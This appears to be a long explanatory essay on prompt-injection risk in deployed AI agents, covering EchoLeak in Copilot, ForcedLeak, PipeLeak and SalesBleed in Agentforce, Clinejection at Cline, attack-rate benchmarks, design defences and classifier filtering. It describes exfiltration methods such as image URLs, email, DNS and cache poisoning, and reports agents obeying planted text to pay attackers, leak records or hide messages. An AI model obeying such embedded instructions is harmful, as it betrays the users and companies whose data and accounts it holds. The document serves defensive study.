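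In a 2020 paper, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter described a boxed myopic agent, which combines a limited reward with a physical box. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent's computer and exchanges messages with it. The agent pursues only the reward it will receive during the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. Anything it causes outside the room comes too late to earn a reward, so it has no incentive to seek power there. The messages can be far richer than a list of permitted answers, but the guarantee depends on the box, because the incentive would return if the agent's actions could affect the outside world and bring a reward before the door opened. The proof also covers only the agent's long-run behaviour, once it has learned enough about its situation, and rests on assumptions about which explanations it favours.

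### Sandboxes in practice

Developers more often rely on a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting other systems. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They recommend using several different kinds of barriers and intrusion-detection software, so that a flaw in one barrier doesn't compromise the whole system.

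A laboratory can physically disconnect the computer from the internet, but Babcock and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect the tests, the monitoring software or the hardware inside the box. They also warn that if a box is too inconvenient, for example because it doesn't work with the tools researchers need, someone may disable an important protection to get on with the job.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that autumn after a research model gained limited internet access, and it now trains frontier models without live access. OpenAI treats sandboxing as one layer of protection, alongside alignment, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring.

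A model without live web access still reads whatever files its developers put in the sandbox. Because that collection is fixed, software can search it in advance for known kinds of attack, which is impossible with web pages that may change at any moment. But this search doesn't show how the model will respond to the files.

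## An office assistant that only staff can type to

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Employees can ask it to summarise their recent emails or find information about a project, and it answers from the company's files and messages. Nobody outside the company can type to it, but in early 2025 an outsider could have stolen company data through it by sending an employee a single email.

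Aim Labs, the research group at the security company Aim Security, discovered this flaw and named it EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

### How an email could carry data out

When an employee asks a question, Copilot first searches for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. It searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). The EchoLeak attack had four steps.

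1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot about something else, and the search brings up part of the email.
3. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

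The second step needs some luck, because a search normally returns only passages close to the question. Aim Labs improved the odds with a long email divided into sections, each with a heading on a different office topic, such as new starters or leave, and the same instructions below it. Aim Labs didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but this simple method was enough to make it return the email for questions on various topics.

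Three safeguards should have stopped the attack. Microsoft's prompt injection classifier missed the email because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but failed to remove those written in one particular format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from any site on request.

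Security researchers call an attack like this "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a file or follow a link. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states that the victim does have to use Copilot now and then, but that is normal at a company that has bought it.

### A boundary around the prompt box

The rule that only staff could type to Copilot was never broken, and Ravia stresses that the leak was possible anyway. If the safety argument is that only staff can reach the model, then X is the set of texts that staff might write. But the employee's question was only part of the prompt. The rest was whatever the search returned, and anyone with the employee's email address could add to that by sending an email. The input premise was therefore false from the day Copilot began to read incoming mail.

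The attack also depended on what else was in the prompt. A stranger who emails the company has no right to its files, but once the email and the files are in the same prompt, the model can use the files to carry out the email's instructions. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the company Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the web browser. The assistant has nine built-in tasks, each of which starts when the user clicks. A choice among nine tasks carries only about 3.2 bits, so this part of the channel was very narrow. But the assistant never checked that a person had made the click, so any other extension in the same browser could forge one with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and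 calendar. Microsoft's mistake was the opposite, since it had checked who was typing but left another route open to text of any length.

### Microsoft's fix

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. A victim would have seen at most a broken image, so this assurance presumably rests on Microsoft's own records.

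Reddy and Gujral describe two kinds of change to Copilot. It now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside material, which makes it harder for data to leave, but the stranger's email can still enter the prompt. Microsoft also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. This restores the input premise but makes Copilot less useful, particularly to a sales team whose most important mail comes from customers.

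Willison observes that most companies respond to such reports by blocking the route out. The next attacker then only needs to find another route. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw that could let an outsider extract information from Copilot. Its notice, *CVE-2026-42824*, classifies the flaw as command injection, the same general category as EchoLeak, and states that the company had already fixed it.

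### Earlier attacks of the same kind

In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules.

Demonstrations against commercial products followed quickly. Willison lists 14 between April 2023 and February 2025, including attacks on ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and, in August 2024, Microsoft Copilot. Reddy and Gujral write that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. That is hard to reconcile with Willison's list, although they are right that nobody had confirmed a real breach, and EchoLeak wasn't one either. By Ravia's account, EchoLeak was new because it avoided two limits at once. Earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious item or could extract only certain data.

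Attackers can also reach an assistant through calendar invitations. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through invitations, emails and shared documents. They demonstrated 14 attacks, some with physical effects, such as operating devices in the user's home. They rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical, which is a judgement of severity, not a success rate. After Google added protections, they lowered their ratings to between very low and medium.

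The assistant reads the title of a calendar invitation when the user asks what is on today. That title is free text, even though an invitation looks more restricted than an email because it has set fields for the title, time and guests.

### How often the attacks succeed

Some researchers run a fixed collection of attacks against each model. Others let the attacker try again after seeing how the model responds, as a determined criminal would.

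The benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026) uses the first method. On average, the attacker compromised 19.6 per cent of the attacked runs according to an AI judge, and 15.4 per cent according to a simpler automatic check. Two small, cheap models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, did worst, at 41.9 and 33.8 per cent. An attack can also stop an agent from doing its job without taking control of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4 per cent of attacked runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent when attacks were present.

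*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested a single agent program in 14,560 runs. Two grading methods gave nearly the same rate of full success, 5.6 and 5.3 per cent, but their rates of partial success differed, with one giving 2.0 per cent and the other 7.3. By the first method, 68.4 per cent of runs ended in an explicit refusal, so most of the protection came from the model's own behaviour.

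The largest test with attackers who adapt was a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

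People who could adapt their attacks succeeded less often than the fixed attacks in *INFUSE*, but the two results are not directly comparable. The tests used different models and definitions of success, and the competition also counted every failed experiment on the way to a working attack. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded.

For a designer facing a persistent attacker, whether any attack succeeded matters more than how often attacks succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, 100 independent attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success.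 The real chance depends heavily on the scenario, since no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in the other 24.

Attackers in the competition had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn, though a more skilled group of attackers might exceed it.

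The researchers then turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a fixed test and ran them again. The attacks succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. The results depend heavily on which model the attacks first beat. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker also doesn't always need to write a new attack for each target. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

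| Test | Attacks | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE* | Fixed | Attacked runs that an AI judge marked as compromised | 19.6% on average |
| *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* | Planted in one agent program's material | Runs in which the attack fully succeeded | 5.3% to 5.6% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | People who adapt | All attempts, including experiments | 0.5% to 8.5% by model |
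| Dziemian and colleagues, rerun | Fixed, all successful before | Attacks that worked on the model tested | 2.5% to 53% by model |

### What the developers publish

Newer models resist these attacks better. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic reports that, among its tests of agents, the model improved most on prompt injection. According to The Decoder, the success rate after 15 attempts in a test by the security company Gray Swan was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with a browser agent.

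Even if those scenarios were a random sample, 129 clean results would show only that the true rate is below about 2.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic has tested its Chrome extension with a program that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. This is a harder test than a fixed list, but it can't include techniques that nobody has found yet.

In a 2026 comparison of disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate changes between 1 and 200 attempts. Without that data, a buyer can't tell whether a low rate for a single attempt would stay low if an attacker keeps trying.

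Even tests by the same outside company may not be comparable. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned its methods against Claude models, so it may be weaker against other models and make them look safer than they are. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a test with Shade, warns against comparing results across models for this reason. The test also planted its attacks only in places that can hold text of any length, so its results don't carry over to short form fields.

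### Attacks on the open web

These rates measure only how often agents follow the planted instructions they encounter. How often real users suffer an attack also depends on how many such instructions their agents encounter, and the evidence on that still consists mostly of individual cases.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two cases that the security company Zscaler documented in July. In both, attackers pushed their sites up the search results and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. One site posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. Zscaler tested the site on its own agent with 26 different models, and four made the payment.

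The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank. No model did so when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. Narrowing the input channel can therefore also remove the information a model needs to recognise a fraud.

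### Marking outside text

Reddy and Gujral suggest placing outside text between special markers and telling the model never to follow commands it finds there. This lets Copilot keep reading customers' emails. But the text still reaches the model, so the protection depends on the model following that instruction and is therefore part of the response premise. Attackers can also write their own markers. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that imitation markers and syntax were among the most successful methods against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

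### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's advice assumes that the model may obey anything it reads. An agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Willison calls the combination "the lethal trifecta", and he cited EchoLeak as another instance. Taking away any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but each is valuable to an office assistant:

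| Removed | What an assistant like Copilot would lose |
|---|---|
| Private data | Answers about the company's own files and messages, which are its main purpose |
| Untrusted content | Emails from customers, documents from partners, public web pages |
| Outside communication | Sending mail, live web searches, links to and images from other sites |

The last of these is harder to remove than it looks. Copilot couldn't send email, but data could still leave through an image in one of its answers. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link can carry stolen data. Designers can therefore miss an output channel as easily as an input channel.

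Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced in February 2026, restricts how data can leave the system. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and switches off some features for which OpenAI can't guarantee that data stays in. Users lose access to current web pages and some of ChatGPT's ability to act on other sites. OpenAI designed the mode for people at particular risk, such as executives and security teams, and doesn't expect most users to need it. A planted instruction can still enter the prompt and distort the answer. The mode therefore supports a narrower claim than the input premise would, which is that the model can't send data out through the blocked routes, whatever it reads.

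An attacker can also do harm without stealing data. In one of the competition's scenarios, a marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user then misses the deadline. The assistant needed access only to private data and untrusted content to do this harm.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third item to include changing anything, as well as communicating outside. Without supervision, an agent may do at most two of these three things in one session: read untrusted input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate outside. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

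Requiring approval for each action makes the assistant less independent. An employee who asks it to sort 200 emails might have to approve 200 small changes, and may soon tire of reading the requests. Approval also protects the user only if the request shows what will really happen. Since a hijacked model can write a misleading summary, the user should see the action as displayed by ordinary software rather than the model's summary.

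The rule still leaves room for harm. An agent that reads strangers' comments and edits a public web page has no private data, but a commenter could tell it to vandalise the page. An agent may also save a note after reading a hostile email, then read that note in a later session that nobody has classed as exposed to untrusted text.

The security researcher Ariel Fogel, quoted in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), considers both Willison's and Meta's rules "helpful heuristics" but not complete defences. He points to research in which attacks worked with only two of the properties present. He also warns that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. The approved Microsoft address in EchoLeak had the same effect.

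Designs such as CaMeL are meant to let an agent keep all three abilities while restricting what untrusted text can influence. Without such a design, a company could run two assistants, one that reads outside mail but no internal files and another that reads the files but no outside mail. Neither could tell an employee which contract a customer is complaining about, because answering requires both the mail and the files.

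## Form fields and issue titles pasted into prompts

A safety argument about a template field can be sound when a designer writes it and fail later, even if nobody changes the field. Suppose a clinic's receptionists choose the reason for each visit from a menu of 12, and software puts their choice into a prompt for a model that drafts reminder letters. The designer reads the letters for all 12 reasons and approves them. Three kinds of change could invalidate that approval.

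If the clinic adds a 200-character box for entering other reasons, the field's capacity rises from 3.6 bits to about 1,314, and the 12 letters the designer read cover almost none of the possible inputs.

If the clinic moves the form to its website, anyone can fill it in. This matters a great deal for the free-text box, because the designer had been relying on receptionists not to attack their own employer. It would hardly matter if the form had only the menu, since a stranger could pick only a reason that the designer had already tested.

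The model that reads the field may also gain new abilities. If the clinic lets it look up patient records and send the letters itself, even the menu needs another review, because the designer approved the 12 texts without considering what the model might do if it could send letters.

Salesforce and Cline, two companies whose AI agents read text from strangers, kept the same input fields but changed what read them. Cline also changed who could trigger its agent. In a large organisation, a different team may make each of these changes without having to consult the safety argument.

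### An enquiry form for salespeople

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts an enquiry form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a record of a "lead", or potential customer. The form's description field accepts 42,000 characters, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. That is about 12,000 tokens at Anthropic's average of about 3.5 characters per token.

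When only salespeople read these descriptions, a strange one wasted a minute of their time. Salesforce then introduced Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that can answer employees' questions about their leads by reading what the visitor wrote.

In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw that visitors could exploit through the form. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma's researchers first asked an agent general-knowledge questions unrelated to sales. The agent answered, which suggested that it would also accept other tasks outside its job. The researchers then compared the form's fields and judged the description field "ideal" for an attack, presumably because fields such as the name and email address are much shorter.

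The attack worked much like EchoLeak. A visitor hid instructions in the description, and when an employee asked about that lead, the agent put data about other leads into the web address of an image. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls it a classic case of his lethal trifecta. Salesforce's software loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and an attacker could have taken it over.

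The flaw, which Noma reported on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce secured the expired domain again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses on 8 September. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that agents can no longer produce or call links to outside sites unless the customer's administrator has approved them. Both repairs restrict where output can go, but not what a visitor can enter or what the agent reads.

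In the weeks between the report and the repair, Salesforce also began requiring a person to confirm certain actions before agents took them. Two August notices in Salesforce's *Security Advisories* name ten such actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details. Salesforce said the measure covered all of Agentforce's standard actions, but the ten it named do not include sending an email.

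### The same form, other ways out

In April 2026 Capsule Security published PipeLeak, a second attack through a public lead form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that when an employee asked the agent to review a lead, the agent followed the instructions in it, looked up customer records and emailed them to an outsider. A list of trusted web addresses doesn't stop this, because an email can carry data in its text without a link. The agent could send many records at once, and Capsule found no limit on the amount.

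Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The instructions arrived through an ordinary field, such as "comments", in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for internal websites. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the agent's behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the data from being sent out. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers.

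Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection was real but called the data leak "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual approval undermines the purpose of an autonomous agent, and blamed insecure default settings. Salesforce was right that requiring approval would have given customers a chance to stop the email, but those who kept the default setting had no such chance and may not have known that the agent was reading text from strangers.

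Salesforce later moved towards Capsule's view of the defaults. According to Claw Times, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that its agents now ask for confirmation by default before taking actions involving email.

In September 2026, Zenity Labs published another scenario, a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the attack starts with the same Web-to-Lead form and sends customer data out without any click by the user. According to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), the data leaves through DNS, the system computers use to find a website's numerical address. An attacker who runs part of that system can read data hidden in the names a computer looks up, even if the computer never opens the site.

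SalesBleed could also make an agent post phishing messages in the company's Slack. A stranger's enquiry could reach employees as a message from their own assistant, which they have more reason to trust than an email from outside. Salesforce has fixed these weaknesses too.

| Attack | Published | How data left | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Image address on an expired but approved domain | Secured the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses |
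| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Email sent by the agent | Repaired the scenario and made confirmation the default for email |
| SalesBleed | September 2026 | DNS lookups | Fixed |

Within a year, three research teams attacked through the same kind of form, and each found a different way to extract data. Each repair was worth making because it closed a working route. But to show that data can't leave, Salesforce would need a complete list of the possible routes, which grows whenever an agent gains a new tool.

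A company could narrow the input by giving the agent only menu choices, such as the visitor's country and product of interest, but the agent could then no longer summarise what the visitor had asked for. Letting the agent read only the first 200 characters of the description field could still leave enough room for an attack.

### An issue title and a command line

Cline is an AI programming assistant with more than 5 million installs. Its developers share and manage its code publicly on the website GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an "issue", which has a title and a description. On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to read each new issue, sort it and write a first reply.

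*Clinejection* (2026) describes a flaw found by the security researcher Adnan Khan, through which the agent could let strangers publish software in Cline's name. The agent's prompt was a template with fields for the issue's number, its title and its author's username. GitHub assigns the number, so that field is narrow. The title is free text written by the issue's author, and the software copied it straight into the prompt.

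Cline configured the software that ran the agent so that anyone could trigger it, even without permission to change the project's files. Cline also gave the agent a shell, which can run any command on the machine, and tools for editing files and reading web pages. Before December, strangers could write issue titles, but only people acted on them. From then on, opening an issue was enough to start a program that could run commands.

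Khan's example of a hostile title is about 200 characters long and presents installing some outside software as a routine step. The harmful commands are in that software, so they don't have to fit in the title, and Claude can't inspect them before they run. The part of the title that identifies the software takes fewer than 30 characters. A stricter length limit would leave an attacker less room to be persuasive, but it would have to be very strict to keep that part out.

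Khan tested the attack on a copy of the project, using his own Anthropic account, and it worked every time. The same model had been the most resistant in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report. But attackers there usually had to cause a plainly harmful action, whereas installing software is a normal part of a programming agent's work. A model's average resistance across many scenarios can be a poor guide to its resistance when the harmful action looks ordinary.

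### From sorting issues to publishing software

Cline had restricted what the agent could do on GitHub, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for its paid use of Claude. Someone who reviewed only the sorting job might have concluded that an attacker could do little more than run up a bill.

But GitHub gives a project's automated jobs a shared cache, where one job can save files for another to reuse. Cline had a second job that published a test version of its software every night, using files from the cache and holding the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could tamper with the cached files, wait for the nightly job to use them, and steal the credentials. The credentials also worked for the regular version, because the services that distribute Cline's software tie credentials to a publisher or package and don't distinguish test versions from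 regular ones.

On 20 November 2025, a month before the agent arrived, GitHub also made such tampering much easier by changing how quickly it clears old files from a full cache. An attack that had been slow and awkward became possible in minutes, from a single run. Cline's maintainers would not have found this change by reviewing changes to their own project.

### The package of 17 February

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. He received only a ticket number in reply, and published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache, and began replacing its credentials.

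The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have Cline publishing credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old credentials. Cline also said it had audited its releases, including 41 on npm, a public library of software packages, and found no unauthorised ones.

Cline had deleted the wrong npm credential. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the one it should have deleted to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The version stayed up for about eight hours, until Cline deprecated it at 11:30. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2026). The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a popular autonomous AI agent unrelated to Cline. Microsoft's threat researchers noticed a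 small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Cline rated the incident low severity in its public advisory (OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, 2026) and pointed out that OpenClaw is not malicious. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs also considered the impact low, partly because the package installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. But another OSV entry, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists the package as malicious code. The low rating fits the harm done but doesn't reflect how much harm was possible, since whoever published the package could have put anything in it.

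The accounts also differ on how the attacker got the credential. Cline's advisory attributes the attack to a compromised credential but doesn't explain how it was compromised or mention the agent that sorted issues. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown person exploited the flaw Khan had found, eight days after he published it. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the credential was stolen. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that somebody came across Khan's test material while he was waiting for Cline to respond, and used it.

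Khan's evidence suggests that the credentials were stolen early. Cline's nightly job failed several times between 31 January and 3 February, in a way typical of a tampered cache. Khan could not establish whether the intruder had come in through the issue-sorting agent, though he considers it the most obvious path. The anonymous message of 10 February also suggests that someone else already had the credentials. The agent no longer existed on 17 February, so if the thief did use it, Snyk's eight days measure the time until the credential was used, not until it was stolen. Removing the agent prevented further attacks through the field, but it could not undo a theft that had probably already happened.

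In its first reply to Khan, Cline wrote that its regular releases needed a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced the exposure. That approval protected Cline's own publishing process, but the person who published version 2.3.0 had the credential and could publish to npm directly.

### A value that was supposed to stay small

This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first launch. The board of inquiry's report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the cause to a single conversion in the guidance software, of a number that had always been small enough to convert on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

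The rocket's guidance units measured its position and movement. Part of their software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number. The conversion fails if the value exceeds 32,767, the largest number this 16-bit format can hold.

The engineers knew about this danger. They had examined every operation that could fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

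Ariane 4's path kept the horizontal bias within the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 used practically the same guidance unit and software, but its horizontal speed built up five times as fast. If the horizontal bias grew in proportion to the speed, a margin of less than fivefold would not have been enough.

Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation, which aligned the guidance unit before lift-off. It kept running after lift-off only so that an Ariane 4 crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its engineers kept the feature so that the software would stay the same, presumably because they were reluctant to change something that worked.

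When the conversion failed, the guidance unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The rule made sense for a random hardware fault, because a second unit could take over. But the second unit ran the same software on the same flight and had failed about 0.05 seconds earlier. The first unit then sent a diagnostic message, which the main computer interpreted as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air and began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

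The 16-bit slot was as wide as before, so the first of the clinic's three changes doesn't apply. The second is the closest match, because the values came from a new source. Checking the size of the number would have caught the problem, and the engineers had already written such checks for four other variables. Code can count the characters in an issue title, but no simple comparison separates a title that describes a fault from one that gives an order.

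### An assumption nobody could find

Partners at several levels of the project jointly decided to leave the variable unprotected, but the board found no reference to the reasons in the program itself. It concluded that the volume of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, so the supplier had no reason to test the unit against that path, and didn't. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to simulate their output instead. The board accepted the technical reasons for this decision but still judged it risky. After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

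So one part of the project knew how fast the rocket would accelerate, and another part had known why the variable needed no protection. The board's recommendations try to bring the two together. They ask the project to:

- show reviewers every restriction on the use of a piece of equipment
- identify the assumptions that the code makes about the size of values, and check them against those restrictions
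- put the flight path into specifications and test requirements
- give the documents that justify the code the same attention as the code.

The board also wanted outside reviewers to examine "the substance of arguments", since confirming that a check took place doesn't show that it was the right check. In this case, the engineers had analysed the variable, but their conclusion was correct for another rocket.

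### What to write down about a field

For a template field, a useful record would state what the field accepts, who can write to it, and what reads it. The last entry has to include the reader's tools and whatever those tools can reach, such as a shared cache. The record should also name the changes that reopen the question. For the two fields in question, it might have looked like this:

| Entry | Salesforce's description field | Cline's issue title |
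|---|---|---|
| Type and length | Free text, up to 42,000 characters | Free text, with room for at least 200 characters |
| Who can write to it | Any visitor to the company's website | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Reader at first | Salespeople | The project's maintainers |
| Later reader | An agent with access to customer records | An agent with a shell, sharing a cache with the publishing job |
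| Change that reopens the question | Connecting an agent to the leads | Adding the agent on 21 December 2025 |

Most of these entries are easy to fill in, but getting someone to read them at the right moment is harder. Ordinary software can help. At Cline, one configuration file contained the prompt template, the list of tools and the setting that let anyone trigger the agent. A program could have compared this file with the record and blocked the change until a reviewer approved giving shell access to an agent that reads issue titles written by strangers. The same program could block any prompt that includes a field with no record.

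Such a check detects only the changes that a company makes itself. The approved domain in ForcedLeak expired, and GitHub changed its cache without touching Cline's project. Entries that depend on somebody else therefore need a date by which a person rechecks them. That takes continuing work and still leaves a gap between checks.

On a platform such as Salesforce's, the record is also split between companies. Salesforce knows how long the description field is and what its agents can do, while the customer knows which forms are public and which agents read them. By calling the PipeLeak route configuration-specific, Salesforce in effect assigned this part of the argument to the customer. Lions and the board thought a supplier should have to declare the operating limits of any mission-critical device. The equivalent here would be to warn administrators, when they connect an agent to leads, that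 the agent will read up to 42,000 characters written by anyone on the internet.

Cline removed its agent, so the maintainers had to sort issues themselves again. Khan had suggested keeping the agent but removing its shell and its ability to change files, so that it could only read files and use the GitHub commands it needed. He also advised keeping the cache out of publishing jobs and using separate credentials for test versions. A hostile title could then still reach the model, but the likely damage would be a mislabelled issue or a misleading reply.

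Salesforce's customers have a harder choice because an agent that answers questions about leads needs both the descriptions and the records. Capsule advises companies in this position to treat all outside input as untrusted, give agents as few powers as possible, and strictly control outgoing email. It also recommends filters that separate data from instructions, but these work only if the software can tell the two apart.

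## Classifiers that screen prompts before the model sees them

General chatbots have to accept text of almost any form, because people use them for almost anything. Their developers narrow the input by content instead. A classifier scores each prompt for signs of a harmful request, and software blocks any that score above a threshold.

A filter's role in the safety argument depends on how X is defined. If X is the set of harmless prompts, the input premise fails whenever the filter lets a harmful one through. If X is whatever the filter lets through, the input premise is true by definition, but the response premise has to hold even for the harmful prompts the filter misses. Either way, the argument depends on how easily an attacker can find such prompts.

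### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a version meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. The researchers focus on these because an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and couldn't tell which were wrong.

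Training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that names permitted and restricted kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for every category. Software then makes more examples by translating these, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train two classifiers on all these examples, along with a pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

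The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the software cuts the answer off.

### A strict prototype and a practical version

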